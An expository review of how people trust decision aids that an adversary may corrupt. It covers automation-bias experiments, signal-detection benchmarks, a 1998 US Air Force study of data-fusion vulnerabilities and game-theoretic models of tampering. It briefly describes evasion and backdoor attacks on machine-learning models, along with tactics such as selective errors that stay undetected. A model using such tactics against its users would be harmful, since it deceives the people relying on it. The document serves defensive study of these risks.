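# Trust in decision aids when an adversary may corrupt their information

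## Decision aids, trust and what an adversary changes

A decision aid is a system that gathers information, interprets it or recommends an action, while a person makes the final decision. Examples include software that marks suspicious spots on a medical scan, a ship's satellite navigation display, a cockpit warning light and a chatbot that a manager consults before signing a contract. All of these make errors, and since the 1980s psychologists and engineers have studied how people cope with them. Most of that work assumes that the errors come from noise, poor design or bad luck. Security researchers instead assume that an adversary, such as a hostile army, a criminal or a dishonest supplier, can corrupt the data that reach the aid, the aid itself or the explanation on its screen. The person must then decide how far to follow an aid that may no longer be the system its makers tested.

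### Terms

A driver uses a navigation app every morning to choose between a motorway and an older road through the hills. Her *trust* in the app is her belief that it will help her when she is uncertain and when its errors could harm her. Her *reliance* is what she does with its recommendation, including whether she takes the recommended road and whether she checks the traffic news first. If she is late, she may rely on an app that she distrusts. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of the field, note that reliance is usually a matter of degree. She may follow the app without checking on ordinary days, but compare it with the traffic news when she has a flight to catch. Trust matters because she cannot inspect the app's traffic model. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when complexity and unexpected situations make it impractical to understand the automation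 fully.

*Calibration* is the match between how much the driver trusts the app and how reliable it is at that moment. *Misuse* is relying on an aid when one should not, and *disuse* is ignoring it when one should rely on it. Parasuraman and Riley gave both words their technical sense in 1997. Both apply to the decision to rely on the aid or ignore it, regardless of how that decision turns out. If the app is right on nine mornings out of ten and the driver on eight, following it is the better policy, and she has not misused it by following it on the morning it is wrong. An aid is *intact* when it works as designed, and *compromised* when an adversary has altered it or fed it false data.

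*Automation bias* is one route to misuse. Mosier and Skitka coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* uses it more narrowly, for deferring to a system's output despite available contrary evidence. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) opens with an air accident that fits the wider definition. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer. The computer listed the matching beacons, and the first was at Bogotá, behind the aircraft. The crew selected the first entry out of habit, and the aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá and flew into a mountain.

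### Why people follow or ignore an aid

Dzindolet and her co-authors, writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, attribute such behaviour to cognitive, social and motivational processes in the human operator.

Automation bias is cognitive, and the evidence for it comes from two sets of experiments. Participants looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for three quarters of a second, and decided whether a soldier was in the picture. In the first set, a program displayed "present" or "absent" before the participant answered. It was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants erred with a probability of .27 when the program was wrong and .13 when it was right, and this pattern did not depend on the program's reliability. In the second set, participants answered before seeing the program's answer. At the end, they chose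 whether their own answers or the program's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Among participants who had learned that the program did far better than they did, 81% still chose their own answers.

Dzindolet and colleagues infer from this that people tend to misuse an aid when they see its answer before deciding and to disuse it when they see the answer afterwards. They rightly call the evidence indirect, because the two sets differ in more than the order of events. The first recorded answers to single pictures, and the second recorded a single choice about payment. The error rates of .27 when the program was wrong and .13 when it was right also need careful interpretation, because a good aid is seldom wrong. If both rates held for the group with the 90% reliable program, then in 1,000 pictures participants would make about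 27 errors where the program was wrong and about 117 where it was right, so most of their errors would come from disagreeing with the program when it was right.

The main social process is a comparison between the perceived reliability of the aid and that of doing the job by hand, and a person relies on whichever seems better. Improving an aid will therefore not increase a person's reliance on it until it seems more reliable than they think they are. Both estimates are prone to error. People overrate their own performance, and they initially expect machines to perform well. Participants told to expect help from the program predicted about 14 errors in 200 pictures, while those told to expect help from a previous participant predicted about 46. Feedback showing that the program had performed better reduced disuse, but other motives for disuse remained. Some participants felt that fairness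 obliged them to earn their coupons by their own work; 44% gave this reason when the helper was human and 17% when it was a program.

The motivational process concerns effort. People work less hard when their contribution seems dispensable, when success seems unlikely to bring them anything, or when the effort outweighs the value of the result. A heavier workload makes the effort more burdensome. Dzindolet and colleagues cite experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people over-relied on an automated monitor only when they had two other tasks to perform by hand. People over-relied on it equally whether its accuracy stayed at 87.5% or at 56.25%, but they watched better when its accuracy alternated between the two. Constant accuracy, high or low, seems to make people less watchful, which can benefit an adversary who leaves an aid's usual behaviour alone for a long time. In combat,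 where errors kill, the framework predicts instead that people will put in more effort and may ignore good aids. Some soldiers interviewed after the Gulf War recalled turning their automated systems off, but those interviews are weak evidence, and Dzindolet and colleagues had not yet run experiments that varied the stakes.

### How well people use a reliable aid

A stricter way to study reliance is to calculate the best result that a person and an aid could reach together and measure how far they fall short of it. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) did this in three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 participants. Each image consisted of blue and orange dots, 52% of one colour and 48% of the other, and the participant had to say which colour was more common. In half of the main trials, an aid displayed its judgment for one second before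 the image appeared. The experimenters told participants, truthfully, that the aid was right 93% of the time.

The measure of performance comes from signal detection theory, which treats each judgment as a reading of noisy evidence. One colour, say orange, counts as the signal. The hit rate H is the share of orange images that the participant calls orange, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of blue images that the participant calls orange. Sensitivity is

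d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and 5 is close to perfection. If the person and the aid make independent errors, and the person weights the two sources of evidence in proportion to their sensitivity, the pair can reach

d′(ideal) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²).

The aid had a d′ of 3 and participants working alone had a d′ of about 2, so the ideal was √13, or about 3.6. With the aid, participants reached about 2.6. Assuming that both colours came up equally often, participants in the first experiment were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, compared with an ideal of about 96%. They would have done better by always copying the aid's answer. Over the three experiments, the aid raised d′ by 0.54 but left it 1.00 below the ideal, so people gained about a third of the available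 benefit.

Part of the loss seems to have come from participants ignoring information the aid gave them. In the first and third experiments, the aid also showed the strength of its evidence as a number, which in principle lets a person follow it when the evidence is strong and overrule it when the evidence is weak. These participants gained no more from the aid than those in the second experiment, who saw only a colour. Awarding points for correct answers in the third experiment also made little difference. Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, covers further attempts with confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and aided performance stayed inefficient in every format.

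The most plausible account is that participants gave too little weight to the aid's judgment when combining it with their own. After a verdict of "orange" from a reliable aid, a person should need to see much less orange before agreeing. Participants moved this threshold in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (0.54 and 0.60 units for the two colours, against an ideal of 1.19). A rival model, in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, fitted the data equally well, but only when that share could vary between people from 0 to 100%. Bartlett and McCarley therefore think this model less likely.

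More realistic tasks have given similar or worse results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), people used a 93% reliable aid to search X-ray images for knives, and did about as well as if they had tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with it. In those experiments, it made little difference whether the aid's verdict came before or after the image, which weakens the case that order alone turns disuse into misuse. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five experiments in which people matching faces with help from a recognition system never reached the accuracy of the system alone. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, found that pairs of people were substantially more efficient than a person with an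 aid.

None of these experiments involved an attack, but one result is directly relevant. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020) compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People came close to the ideal with the worst aid and fell far short of it with the better ones, because they gave all the aids little weight, which is correct for an aid that is nearly worthless. This habit wastes much of the benefit of a sound aid, but it also limits the damage if an adversary corrupts the aid. Whether it counts as disuse depends on how likely corruption is, which the participants had no reason to consider because they had an accurate figure for the aid's reliability.

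### Faults and attacks

Random faults occur regardless of what is at stake, but an adversary can wait for a decision that matters and make the error look like normal operation. Nobody arranged the list of beacons to mislead the crew over Colombia, but a saboteur with access to the database could have put the wrong beacon first on one chosen flight and left every other list alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines attacks as deliberate interference and excludes ordinary inaccuracy. Several of the attacks it classifies depend on concealment. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input, often too slightly for people to see, and the model misclassifies it. In a backdoor attack, the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger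 the error, so a test without the pattern may not reveal the attack.

An adversary may want people to believe a false output, which exploits misuse, or to abandon a sound aid, which may be easier to achieve. People respond less to alarms that have gone off wrongly before, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Someone who cannot disable an alarm may therefore be able to set it off repeatedly until the staff ignore it.

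General research on deception suggests that both aims are realistic. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, a review by Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), describes how people tend to believe incoming information whatever their mental workload, and how false information they remember can keep influencing their judgment after a correction. Warnings and scepticism reduce the effect of falsehoods, but scepticism towards an intact aid is disuse. The review also covers malinformation, which is true information used to cause harm. In the driver's case, this could be a flood of accurate reports about every past failure of her app.

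An attack can deny information, so that it does not arrive; degrade it, so that it arrives late, incomplete or less accurate; or falsify it, so that it arrives on time and is wrong. Each can happen to the data, to the aid or to the presentation of the result. With the navigation app the combinations look like this:

| Target | Deny | Degrade | Falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Traffic reports stop | Reports come late or cover few roads | Invented reports show a jam on a clear road |
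| Aid | The app does not respond | Corrupted training data worsen all its forecasts | An altered model errs only on trips to one address |
| Presentation | The map goes blank | False alerts crowd the screen | A convincing reason accompanies the wrong road |

Denial is the easiest to notice, and a driver with a blank map knows she must decide for herself. Falsified data are harder to notice, since the app may work as designed and still give a wrong answer, and inspecting the software would reveal no fault. If the fault is in the presentation, the correct answer may be in the system but not reach her.

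The NIST taxonomy similarly sorts attacks on predictive systems by goal: to break availability, to violate integrity (that is, to make the system produce outputs that serve the attacker) or to compromise privacy. Denial belongs to the first group and falsification to the second, while general damage to a model's accuracy can count as a loss of availability, because users no longer get a reliable service. Privacy attacks can matter even to a driver choosing a road, because an adversary who has extracted the details of a model can design better attacks on it. Vassilev and colleagues also list what an attacker may control: training data and their labels, the model's parameters, its source code, the inputs it receives in use, or only the ability to send it queries. For predictive systems, that list ends at the model's output, but a decision aid also presents the output to a person as a map, a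 colour or a sentence, and an attacker can interfere with that presentation too.

### A worked example of belief in compromise

How much suspicion should make a person stop following an aid? Suppose that the navigation app picks the faster road on 95% of mornings when it is intact and on 20% when it is compromised. The driver alone picks it on 80%. She puts the chance of compromise at 10%. If she follows the app, her expected accuracy is the average over the two states, weighted by their chances:

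0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.855 + 0.020 = 0.875.

At 87.5% the app still beats her own 80%, so she should follow it in spite of her suspicion. To find the break-even point, write p for the chance of compromise. Following the app then gives

0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.20 × p = 0.95 − 0.75p,

which equals 0.80 when p = 0.20. Below a 20% chance of compromise she does better with the app, and above it she does better alone.

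One morning she follows the app, and a colleague who left at the same time by the other road arrives well ahead of her. The error could have come from either state:

- compromised and wrong: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.080
- intact and wrong: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045

The total chance of an error was 0.125, and the compromised state accounts for 0.080 of it. By Bayes' rule the chance of compromise is now 0.080 / 0.125 = 0.64. If the compromise persists, the expected accuracy of the app on the next morning is

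0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.20 = 0.342 + 0.128 = 0.47,

and she should decide for herself. One error has carried her from a comfortable margin in favour of the app to a large one against it. There is still a 36% chance that the app is intact and that she is giving up a good aid because of an ordinary mistake.

She can keep checking the app's answers without following them. A compromised app is right with probability 0.20 and an intact one with probability 0.95, so each confirmed correct answer multiplies the odds of compromise by 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. After one correct answer, the chance of compromise falls from 64% to 27%. After a second it falls to 7%, and under the rule, she starts following the app again. An adversary who understands this can win back her trust by letting the app be right twice.

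The calculation assumes that a compromised app has a fixed error rate, which is not true under a selective attack. Suppose the compromised app behaves normally on 99 mornings out of 100 and always errs on the hundredth, when the driver has a flight to catch. Its overall accuracy is then 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. An error is now only 1.19 times as likely from a compromised app as from an intact one, so a confirmed error raises her suspicion that the app is compromised from 10% to about 12%. Even at a 20% chance of compromise, the old break-even point, the app's average accuracy would be 94.8%, so she would usually do better to follow it. But on the morning of the flight its accuracy would be 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, lower than she could manage alone. The average hides this drop because it gives that morning the same weight as any other, even though the adversary singled it out.

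The example also assumes that the app was either compromised from the start or never compromised. Under that assumption, ten confirmed correct answers in a row reduce the chance of compromise to about one in fifty million, and a single later error hardly raises it. That conclusion is wrong if someone broke into the app on the eleventh day. A driver who allows for the app becoming compromised later has to give old evidence less weight, so her trust must change from trial to trial with the app's recent record.

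The adversary can also lead a driver to abandon an intact app by falsifying a single report. If it invents a traffic jam early on, the driver sees one confirmed error, arrives at 64% by the reasoning above, and goes back to her own judgment. Her accuracy then falls from 95% to 80% for as long as she doesn't use the app.

All of this depends on what counts as "confirmed". The colleague's arrival was good evidence because it did not come through the app. If the driver had checked the recommendation against a radio bulletin that used the same traffic reports, a false report would have corrupted both, and their agreement would have raised her confidence without justification. The same problem arises in data fusion, which combines several sensors or sources into one estimate, when sources that look separate share an origin.

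## How US Air Force studies mapped the information an aid depends on

In April 1996 the US Air Force commissioned engineers at the State University of New York at Buffalo to study what an enemy could do to a commander who depends on data fusion. In *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making*, Llinas, Drury and colleagues (1998) traced the *information dependencies* of a data fusion aid, meaning the information that the aid or the person needs to reach a correct judgment. Anyone who knows these dependencies can work out which false inputs would change a decision and which apparently separate sources would fail together.

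The study was part of a wider military interest in information warfare. In draft doctrine of October 1996, Air Force planners described the mind of the enemy's decision maker as the critical battlefield. One of their examples was to insert false data into a radar's data stream so that anti-aircraft missiles would miss. They also hoped that an enemy who lost confidence in its information systems would fall back on less technical means. Inserting false data exploits misuse, while the loss of confidence causes disuse. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) examined the threat for the Air Force in terms of how people understand events.

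The Buffalo project had four aims: to model decisions between two opponents who both have aids, to represent the adversary in that model, to assess which information was vulnerable, and to examine how far decisions worsen when information is missing or degraded. Llinas and colleagues admit that they did not achieve all four. They had a general model and an account of vulnerabilities, but they had not worked out the model in detail or concentrated on the adversary. Gaps in earlier research had held them up. Studies of trust in automation had not considered aids whose data an enemy might have corrupted, and surprisingly little work had examined how much a given piece of information is worth to a decision.

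### Two commanders and two aids

For each side, the model includes a commander, a data-fusion aid and the battlefield. Sensors collect data about the surroundings and both forces. The aid combines these data with stored records and displays the result to the commander, whose orders change the battlefield. The commander also gets information outside the aid, from the news or colleagues, and these unofficial sources can improve or harm a decision.

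An enemy can interfere with this flow from outside or inside the aid. Outside interference changes what the sensors observe. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies dropped two bombs on the Pas de Calais for every bomb on Normandy, to mislead the Germans about where the troops would land. A German report of those bombs could be accurate and still support the wrong conclusion. Inside interference changes data within the aid, for instance through malicious software. Securing the computers helps only against inside interference.

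Both sides follow the same steps in the model, but their technology and culture may differ. Llinas and colleagues found no research on how culture affects decisions against an adversary, so they drew on management books that contrast American, Japanese and Arab business habits. Those books' generalisations about bonuses and negotiating styles are a poor basis for predicting what an air-defence commander will do.

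### A false track in the fusion system

The fusion aid in the study follows a general four-level scheme from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence group. The levels are locating and identifying objects, interpreting the situation, assessing threats, and adjusting the process itself. An invented example shows what each level needs. A commander defends a coast with a northern and a southern radar. An adversary has broken into the northern radar's data link and inserts echoes of a nonexistent bomber flying towards the coast at 250 metres per second.

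Level 1 begins by aligning the data. The software needs each radar's location, known errors, clock and coordinate system so that reports from different places refer to the same map and moment. Alignment does not test whether reports are true, so it converts the false echoes too. The adversary could also attack the alignment data. If it shifted the northern radar's clock by four seconds, the two radars would report positions a kilometre apart for a real aircraft flying at the same speed, and the display might show two aircraft.

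The software then decides which echoes belong to which object. It lists possible explanations, scores them and selects the best combination. Listing the explanations is the step that depends most on knowledge of the outside world, such as how aircraft behave, how crowded the sky is and how often a radar gives false alarms. If the list omits the true explanation, the later steps cannot recover it. For example, a list that contains "new aircraft", "known aircraft" and "radar noise" has no entry for an echo that an intruder inserted. A steady row of such echoes doesn't look like noise, so the software chooses "new aircraft".

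Many systems estimate an aircraft's position and speed with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the aircraft should be at the next observation, then combines that prediction with the measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. A false bomber will produce a smooth track if its invented echoes fit the filter's assumptions about motion. Real tracks are vulnerable too, because the filter cannot remove a systematic error. A false offset can look like a turn, which makes the software widen the area where it searches for the next echo. In a crowded sky, echoes from neighbouring aircraft then fall inside that area, and the software may attach them to the wrong track or lose the track.

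Errors at this stage also affect identification, since the software may assign one aircraft's features to another. With images, the risk depends on when the system combines them. Combining raw pixels requires the closest alignment, combining extracted features requires less, and combining judgments already made from each image requires the least. A small false offset may therefore cause a pixel-based system to fail while a system that combines judgments still works.

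Level 2 groups the tracks into a situation, such as a bomber with two escorts on a known attack route. Level 3 assesses whether that situation is a threat. A threat requires a lethal capability, an opportunity to use it and an intention to do so. Both levels compare current tracks with stored knowledge. The table lists the main kinds of stored knowledge, with examples of what a false entry could do.

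| Stored knowledge | Use | Possible effect of a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Air corridors and flight plans | Identifying aircraft by their planned routes | A real bomber passes for an airliner |
| Tactics and usual behaviour | Recognising patterns of activity | The invented track matches the start of a known attack |
| Terrain | Predicting what each sensor can see | A hill seems to explain why the southern radar sees nothing |
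| Enemy forces | Judging intentions and likely targets | A bomber squadron appears at the airfield where the track begins |
| Enemy weapons and sensors | Judging capability | The bomber seems able to fire from farther away |
| Own forces | Judging vulnerability | A defended harbour appears undefended |

The adversary could have prepared some of these entries years earlier. Much of the stored knowledge comes from peacetime intelligence, so an adversary can stage misleading manoeuvres during its exercises and let the other side record them. Llinas and colleagues list weaknesses that make such preparation useful: the knowledge relies on the past and on published doctrine, developers may fail to check it for consistency, and the software treats unexpected events as anomalies when they could be clues. The deception succeeds only if the aid still produces an answer. If the adversary interferes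 too much, the aid jams and the commander notices.

Counting sensors is a poor measure of safety because the aid may rely on the same terrain record to interpret several of them. If a false hill in that record makes the aid disregard the lack of reports from the southern radar, a ground observer and a patrol boat, one entry has disabled three checks. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail together.

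Level 4, which many older systems lacked, adjusts how data is collected and processed. It may point another sensor at the bomber, which would probably expose it. To choose an adjustment, it needs a measure of how good the current estimate is and knowledge of how each adjustment would affect that measure. If the adversary falsifies the measure so that the track seems certain, nothing would prompt the aid to check it again. Redirecting sensors well also helps against deception from outside, because deceivers watch those sensors to learn whether the deception is working.

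### The same track in the commander's mind

For the human side, Llinas and colleagues adapted the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 model of *situation awareness*. Its three levels are perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The commander then chooses an action and learns from the result.

At the first level, the false bomber appears as a bright symbol on the screen. To perceive the situation correctly, the commander must look at each relevant element long enough and often enough to judge how it is changing. People attend most to whatever is large, bright or well placed, and to sources that have recently been useful. They also tend to overlook the absence of a signal, even when it is informative. The southern radar's silence may be the best evidence that the bomber does not exist, but nothing on the screen shows that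 silence.

Understanding a situation requires a sound mental picture and correct data. Experienced commanders usually recognise a familiar pattern or, if none fits, build a story that connects the pieces, rather than compare every possible explanation. They then use the story to decide what information to look for next. A commander who has concluded that an air raid is under way will look for escorts and missile launches, and may stop looking once the story seems good enough. This habit also lets experts decide quickly and usually correctly, so training it out of them would be a mistake.

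Projection depends entirely on the commander's picture of the situation, but it also gives the commander a way to test that picture. A real bomber should cross the southern radar's field of view within a few minutes. If it doesn't appear, a commander who predicted the crossing and remembers to check for it can revise the picture. Both predicting and checking are harder under stress or when working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, is heavily loaded.

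If the commander launches interceptors and they find nothing, that is evidence of a false track. But people tend to interpret feedback as support for their decisions, so the commander may conclude that the launch made the bomber turn back. An enemy can encourage such errors by first allowing its opponent some successes with the same cues, so that the opponent keeps using them after they become misleading.

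These links between mental habits and errors come from reasoning about the model, and nobody at Buffalo observed commanders making the errors. Llinas and colleagues list 19 ways the stages can fail and link limited working memory to 11 of them. Limited working memory is therefore a plausible general weakness, but knowing this does little to help a designer predict which error a particular attack will cause.

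### Where information goes missing

Even an uncorrupted aid shows the commander less than the sensors could have recorded. Some information is lost at the sensors, whose sensitivity and position limit what they can detect. Fusion loses more by condensing many readings into a few estimates. The display may then omit part of the result or present it in a form that the commander cannot absorb in time.

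In the coastal example, the fusion system's file on the bomber may record that only the northern radar contributed to the track. If the display normally draws the same symbol for tracks from one sensor and tracks from three, the commander will not see that the track came from a single radar, and the adversary does not have to hide it.

A commander's understanding of how the aid works can make up for such a loss. For example, a commander who knows that a symbol may be based on a single radar can ask which sensors support it before launching anything. But this knowledge can also act as a fourth filter. A commander who has learned that the northern radar often shows false targets in rough weather may dismiss a real bomber on a stormy night, and an adversary who knows this can wait for a storm before attacking.

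### Conditions that make a decision easier to corrupt

The damage a false track does depends partly on whether the aid describes the battlefield or suggests actions. Llinas and colleagues expect a commander to depend more on descriptions as trust rises. They expect an experienced commander to treat suggested actions mainly as reminders, at least in routine cases, and to rely on them more as the plan becomes more complicated. They offer these as reasonable guesses. Better sensors and processors supply more information, but sometimes more than a person can use, which lowers awareness of the situation.

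Complexity grows with the number of elements, the connections between them and the speed at which they change. All three take up limited attention and working memory. Long practice helps by building a good mental model, which lets a person treat many details as one familiar pattern. But an adversary who knows the pattern can supply the details that make a person recognize it.

Stress narrows attention, so the commander may study the bomber and miss everything else. It also reduces working memory, which leaves the commander with a cruder picture of the situation. The commander then looks in the wrong places, and the errors reinforce each other. An adversary can add to the stress by causing the commander to have too much information or too little.

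Uncertainty matters because people do not combine evidence as Bayes' rule requires. The more uncertain the data, the more people's habits and shortcuts can decide the outcome. Research that Llinas and colleagues cite, some of it with Patriot air-defence missile officers, found that the order of the evidence also affected probability estimates, aircraft identification and decisions to engage. An adversary who controls only the timing of reports could therefore influence a decision without falsifying any of them.

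People differ in how well they pick out relevant details from a cluttered background, and testing this ability might help select operators. Training changes what operators look for. Studies of fighter pilots found that experts solved many possible problems before take-off, even though no flight went exactly as planned. In the air, they spent much of their effort confirming that events matched their expectations. This preparation saves time under stress, but it also helps an enemy who can supply the signs they expect.

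Self-confidence reduces reliance, because people weigh the aid against their own skill. Workload and perceived risk alter that balance in a model by the engineer Riley. Riley's experiments supported only some of the proposed links and led to a more complicated version that added fatigue and learning about the system. A false track could therefore affect two equally trusting officers differently if one is tired or doubts their own judgment.

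Llinas and colleagues distinguish three expectations involved in trust, drawing on work by the sociologist Barber that Muir applied to machines. A person expects the aid to behave consistently, to be competent and to serve its user's interests. Corrupted data can make a sound program erratic or incompetent, and occasional sabotage can make it work against its user only some of the time and serve that user well otherwise. Llinas and colleagues conclude that people have little tolerance for automation failures, but people can withdraw their trust only after an error that they notice. They also mention experiments in complex tasks where operators accepted errors that experimenters had planted in an aid and remained highly confident in it.

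### What a piece of information is worth

To decide which data to protect, one needs a measure of their value. Llinas and colleagues review several, and two measures from the information scientist Yovits expose a difficulty that matters under attack. His measure of the *amount* of information depends on how firmly a person favours one action over others. With m possible actions and a probability P of choosing each, the amount is

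I = m × (sum of all P²) − 1.

A commander who is equally likely to launch interceptors or hold them back has I = 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) − 1 = 0. If the false bomber raises the probability of launching to 90%, I = 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) − 1 = 0.64. By this measure, the commander has gained information from the lie, because the commander is now more decided. Yovits therefore defines the *value* of information separately, as the change in the person's performance, and the false bomber's value is negative. But during an engagement, the commander can feel more certain without yet seeing that performance has dropped.

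A formula by the psychologist Wendt covers the simple case of two possible situations and two actions. In a hypothetical example, 20% of unidentified aircraft approaching the coast are hostile. Holding back against a hostile aircraft causes the commander a loss of 100 units, launching against a harmless one causes a loss of 20, and correct decisions cause no loss. Without an aid, the average loss per aircraft would be 0.20 × 100 = 20 units for always holding back and 0.80 × 20 = 16 for always launching, so the commander should always launch.

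Now add an aid that classifies both hostile and harmless aircraft correctly with probability q. Its value V is the reduction in expected loss:

V = 16 − (1 − q) × (20 + 16).

With q = 0.90, following the aid results in a loss of 3.6 units per aircraft, so the aid is worth 12.4 units. If q falls to about 0.56, the aid is worth nothing and the commander would do just as well by launching every time.

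### A small game with a corrupted aid

Wendt's formula treats errors as chance events, but an adversary chooses them, so Llinas and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another. Their basic model has a sender who transmits information and a receiver who acts on it and may respond. The extended version adds a third party between them who can read the messages, alter them, add random noise or impersonate the sender. The sender may also use the third party to spread lies. They give no numbers, but the coastal aid can supply some, with the aid as the sender, the commander as the receiver and the adversary as the third party.

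Random noise does limited harm. If the adversary replaces half of the messages with coin tosses, q falls to 0.70, and the loss from following the aid is 10.8 units per aircraft, which is still better than 16. If the adversary reverses every message, the loss rises to 32.4 for a commander who follows the aid without knowing this. But a commander who discovers the reversal can bring the loss back to 3.6 by doing the opposite of what the aid recommends, because messages that are always reversed carry as much information as the originals.

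Selective interference does more damage per altered message. The adversary knows which aircraft are its own, so it can change only the correct warnings about them from "hostile" to "harmless". This affects 0.20 × 0.90, or 18% of messages. A commander who follows the aid then loses 20 units from missed attacks and 1.6 from ordinary false alarms, a total of 21.6. Reversing the same number of messages at random would raise the loss to only about 8.8. Under these assumptions, inventing threats requires changing more messages, since the adversary must alter 72% of them to turn every correct "harmless" into "hostile", and the loss reaches 18.

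The commander can respond by ignoring the aid and always launching, which gives the following expected losses per aircraft:

| Commander's policy | Aid intact | Warnings suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the aid | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Always launch | 16 | 16 |

If the adversary suppresses warnings in a randomly chosen share p of encounters, following the aid leads to a loss of 3.6 + 18p. This equals 16, the loss from always launching, when p is about 0.69. A commander who knows p should therefore follow the aid when p is below 0.69 and always launch when it is above. The adversary cannot raise this commander's loss above 16, but it can raise an unsuspecting commander's loss to 21.6. It also gains if the commander wrongly believes that p is high, because ignoring an intact aid adds 12.4 units of loss per aircraft.

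The basic model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Research on such games has shown that both players can choose their best strategies and still both do worse than they would with some other pair of strategies. The example can reproduce this if we assume that the adversary gains whatever the commander loses, minus 2 units for each suppression because of the risk of exposure. Against a commander who knows p, the adversary's best choice is p = 0.69. The commander then loses 16 units, and the adversary gains 16 − 1.38, or about 14.6.

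Both would do better if the adversary left the aid alone and the commander followed it for one aircraft in ten. The commander would lose 0.1 × 3.6 + 0.9 × 16 = 14.76, and the adversary would gain the same 14.76, with nothing deducted for tampering. They cannot reach this arrangement, because a commander who knew the aid was intact would follow it every time. If the commander suspected nothing, the adversary would suppress every warning and gain 19.6, so remaining undetected is worth about 5 units per aircraft.

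Real opponents do not know each other's costs and options so precisely. Llinas and colleagues consider the existing models too simple to apply directly to information warfare, and note that working out what the opponent wants may matter more than processing the messages. The US defence research agency DARPA later pursued this idea in a programme called RAID. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes how the programme investigated whether software could estimate an enemy's goals and deceptions in real time.

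### How far the account can be extended

The Buffalo model assumes one experienced commander who knows both the task and the aid. That commander can recognise familiar situations and compensate for gaps in the display, while a newcomer may not know which sensors a symbol is based on. The model also leaves out the effects of working in a group, although most command posts contain several people. A colleague with a separate source could expose the false bomber, but a group can also suppress doubts or treat five people's readings of one screen as five separate confirmations.

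It also concentrates on tactical decisions, which people make under time pressure and mostly from the aid's display. A commander planning a campaign over several weeks could send a patrol to check a suspicious report, but the enemy could use the same weeks to plant supporting evidence in other sources. The list of dependencies probably applies to slower decisions better than the account of stress and narrowed attention does.

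The study's largest limitation is its shortage of measurements. It is mainly a review and a set of models, and it does not show how much worse a decision becomes when a clock is wrong by four seconds or a terrain file contains a false hill. Llinas and colleagues acknowledge that data fusion specialists had not systematically measured how sensitive their filters were to wrong assumptions.

Simulation can supply some of these figures. In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) use a purpose-built strategy game in which, at carefully chosen moments, they alter what a decision-support system observes and record the consequences. Their systems learned by trial and error in simulation, so their weak points may not resemble those of a 1990s fusion system. Experiments with people are needed to find out how a person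 reacts to a compromised aid. The Buffalo researchers later developed a scale for measuring trust and tested operators whom they had warned of sabotage.

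## How operators behave when told that their aid may be sabotaged

An observer can't tell how much an operator trusts an aid from whether she follows it, because people sometimes rely on aids they distrust. Experiments on sabotage therefore need a separate measure of trust. The Buffalo group developed one during the project that produced Llinas and colleagues' model of commanders and aids.

### From words to a questionnaire

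Earlier questionnaires were based on their authors' theories of trust, and some borrowed ideas from research on romantic partners. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) started instead from how people use words related to trust. They wanted to know whether distrust is the opposite of trust, and whether trust in a machine resembles trust in a person.

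In the first stage, seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and distrust in writing and judged whether each of 138 words was related to trust. The researchers added words from the descriptions to the list and dropped most of the words that at least four students thought irrelevant. They also dropped ambiguous words such as "assertion", which some students linked to trust and others to its absence. By their count, 96 words remained.

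In the second stage, 120 people from the university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust, on a seven-point scale. Each person rated the words for one of the two concepts and in one of three contexts: trust in general, trust between people, or trust in automated systems. The correlation between the words' average ratings for trust and for distrust was −.96 for trust in general and −.95 in each of the other contexts. The three contexts also gave similar results, and "trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability" were among the five words most related to trust in all of them. However, people gave milder ratings for distrust of other people than for trust in them, perhaps because distrusting a person feels unpleasant, and this difference did not appear for automated systems. Jian and colleagues concluded that a single scale could cover trust and distrust.

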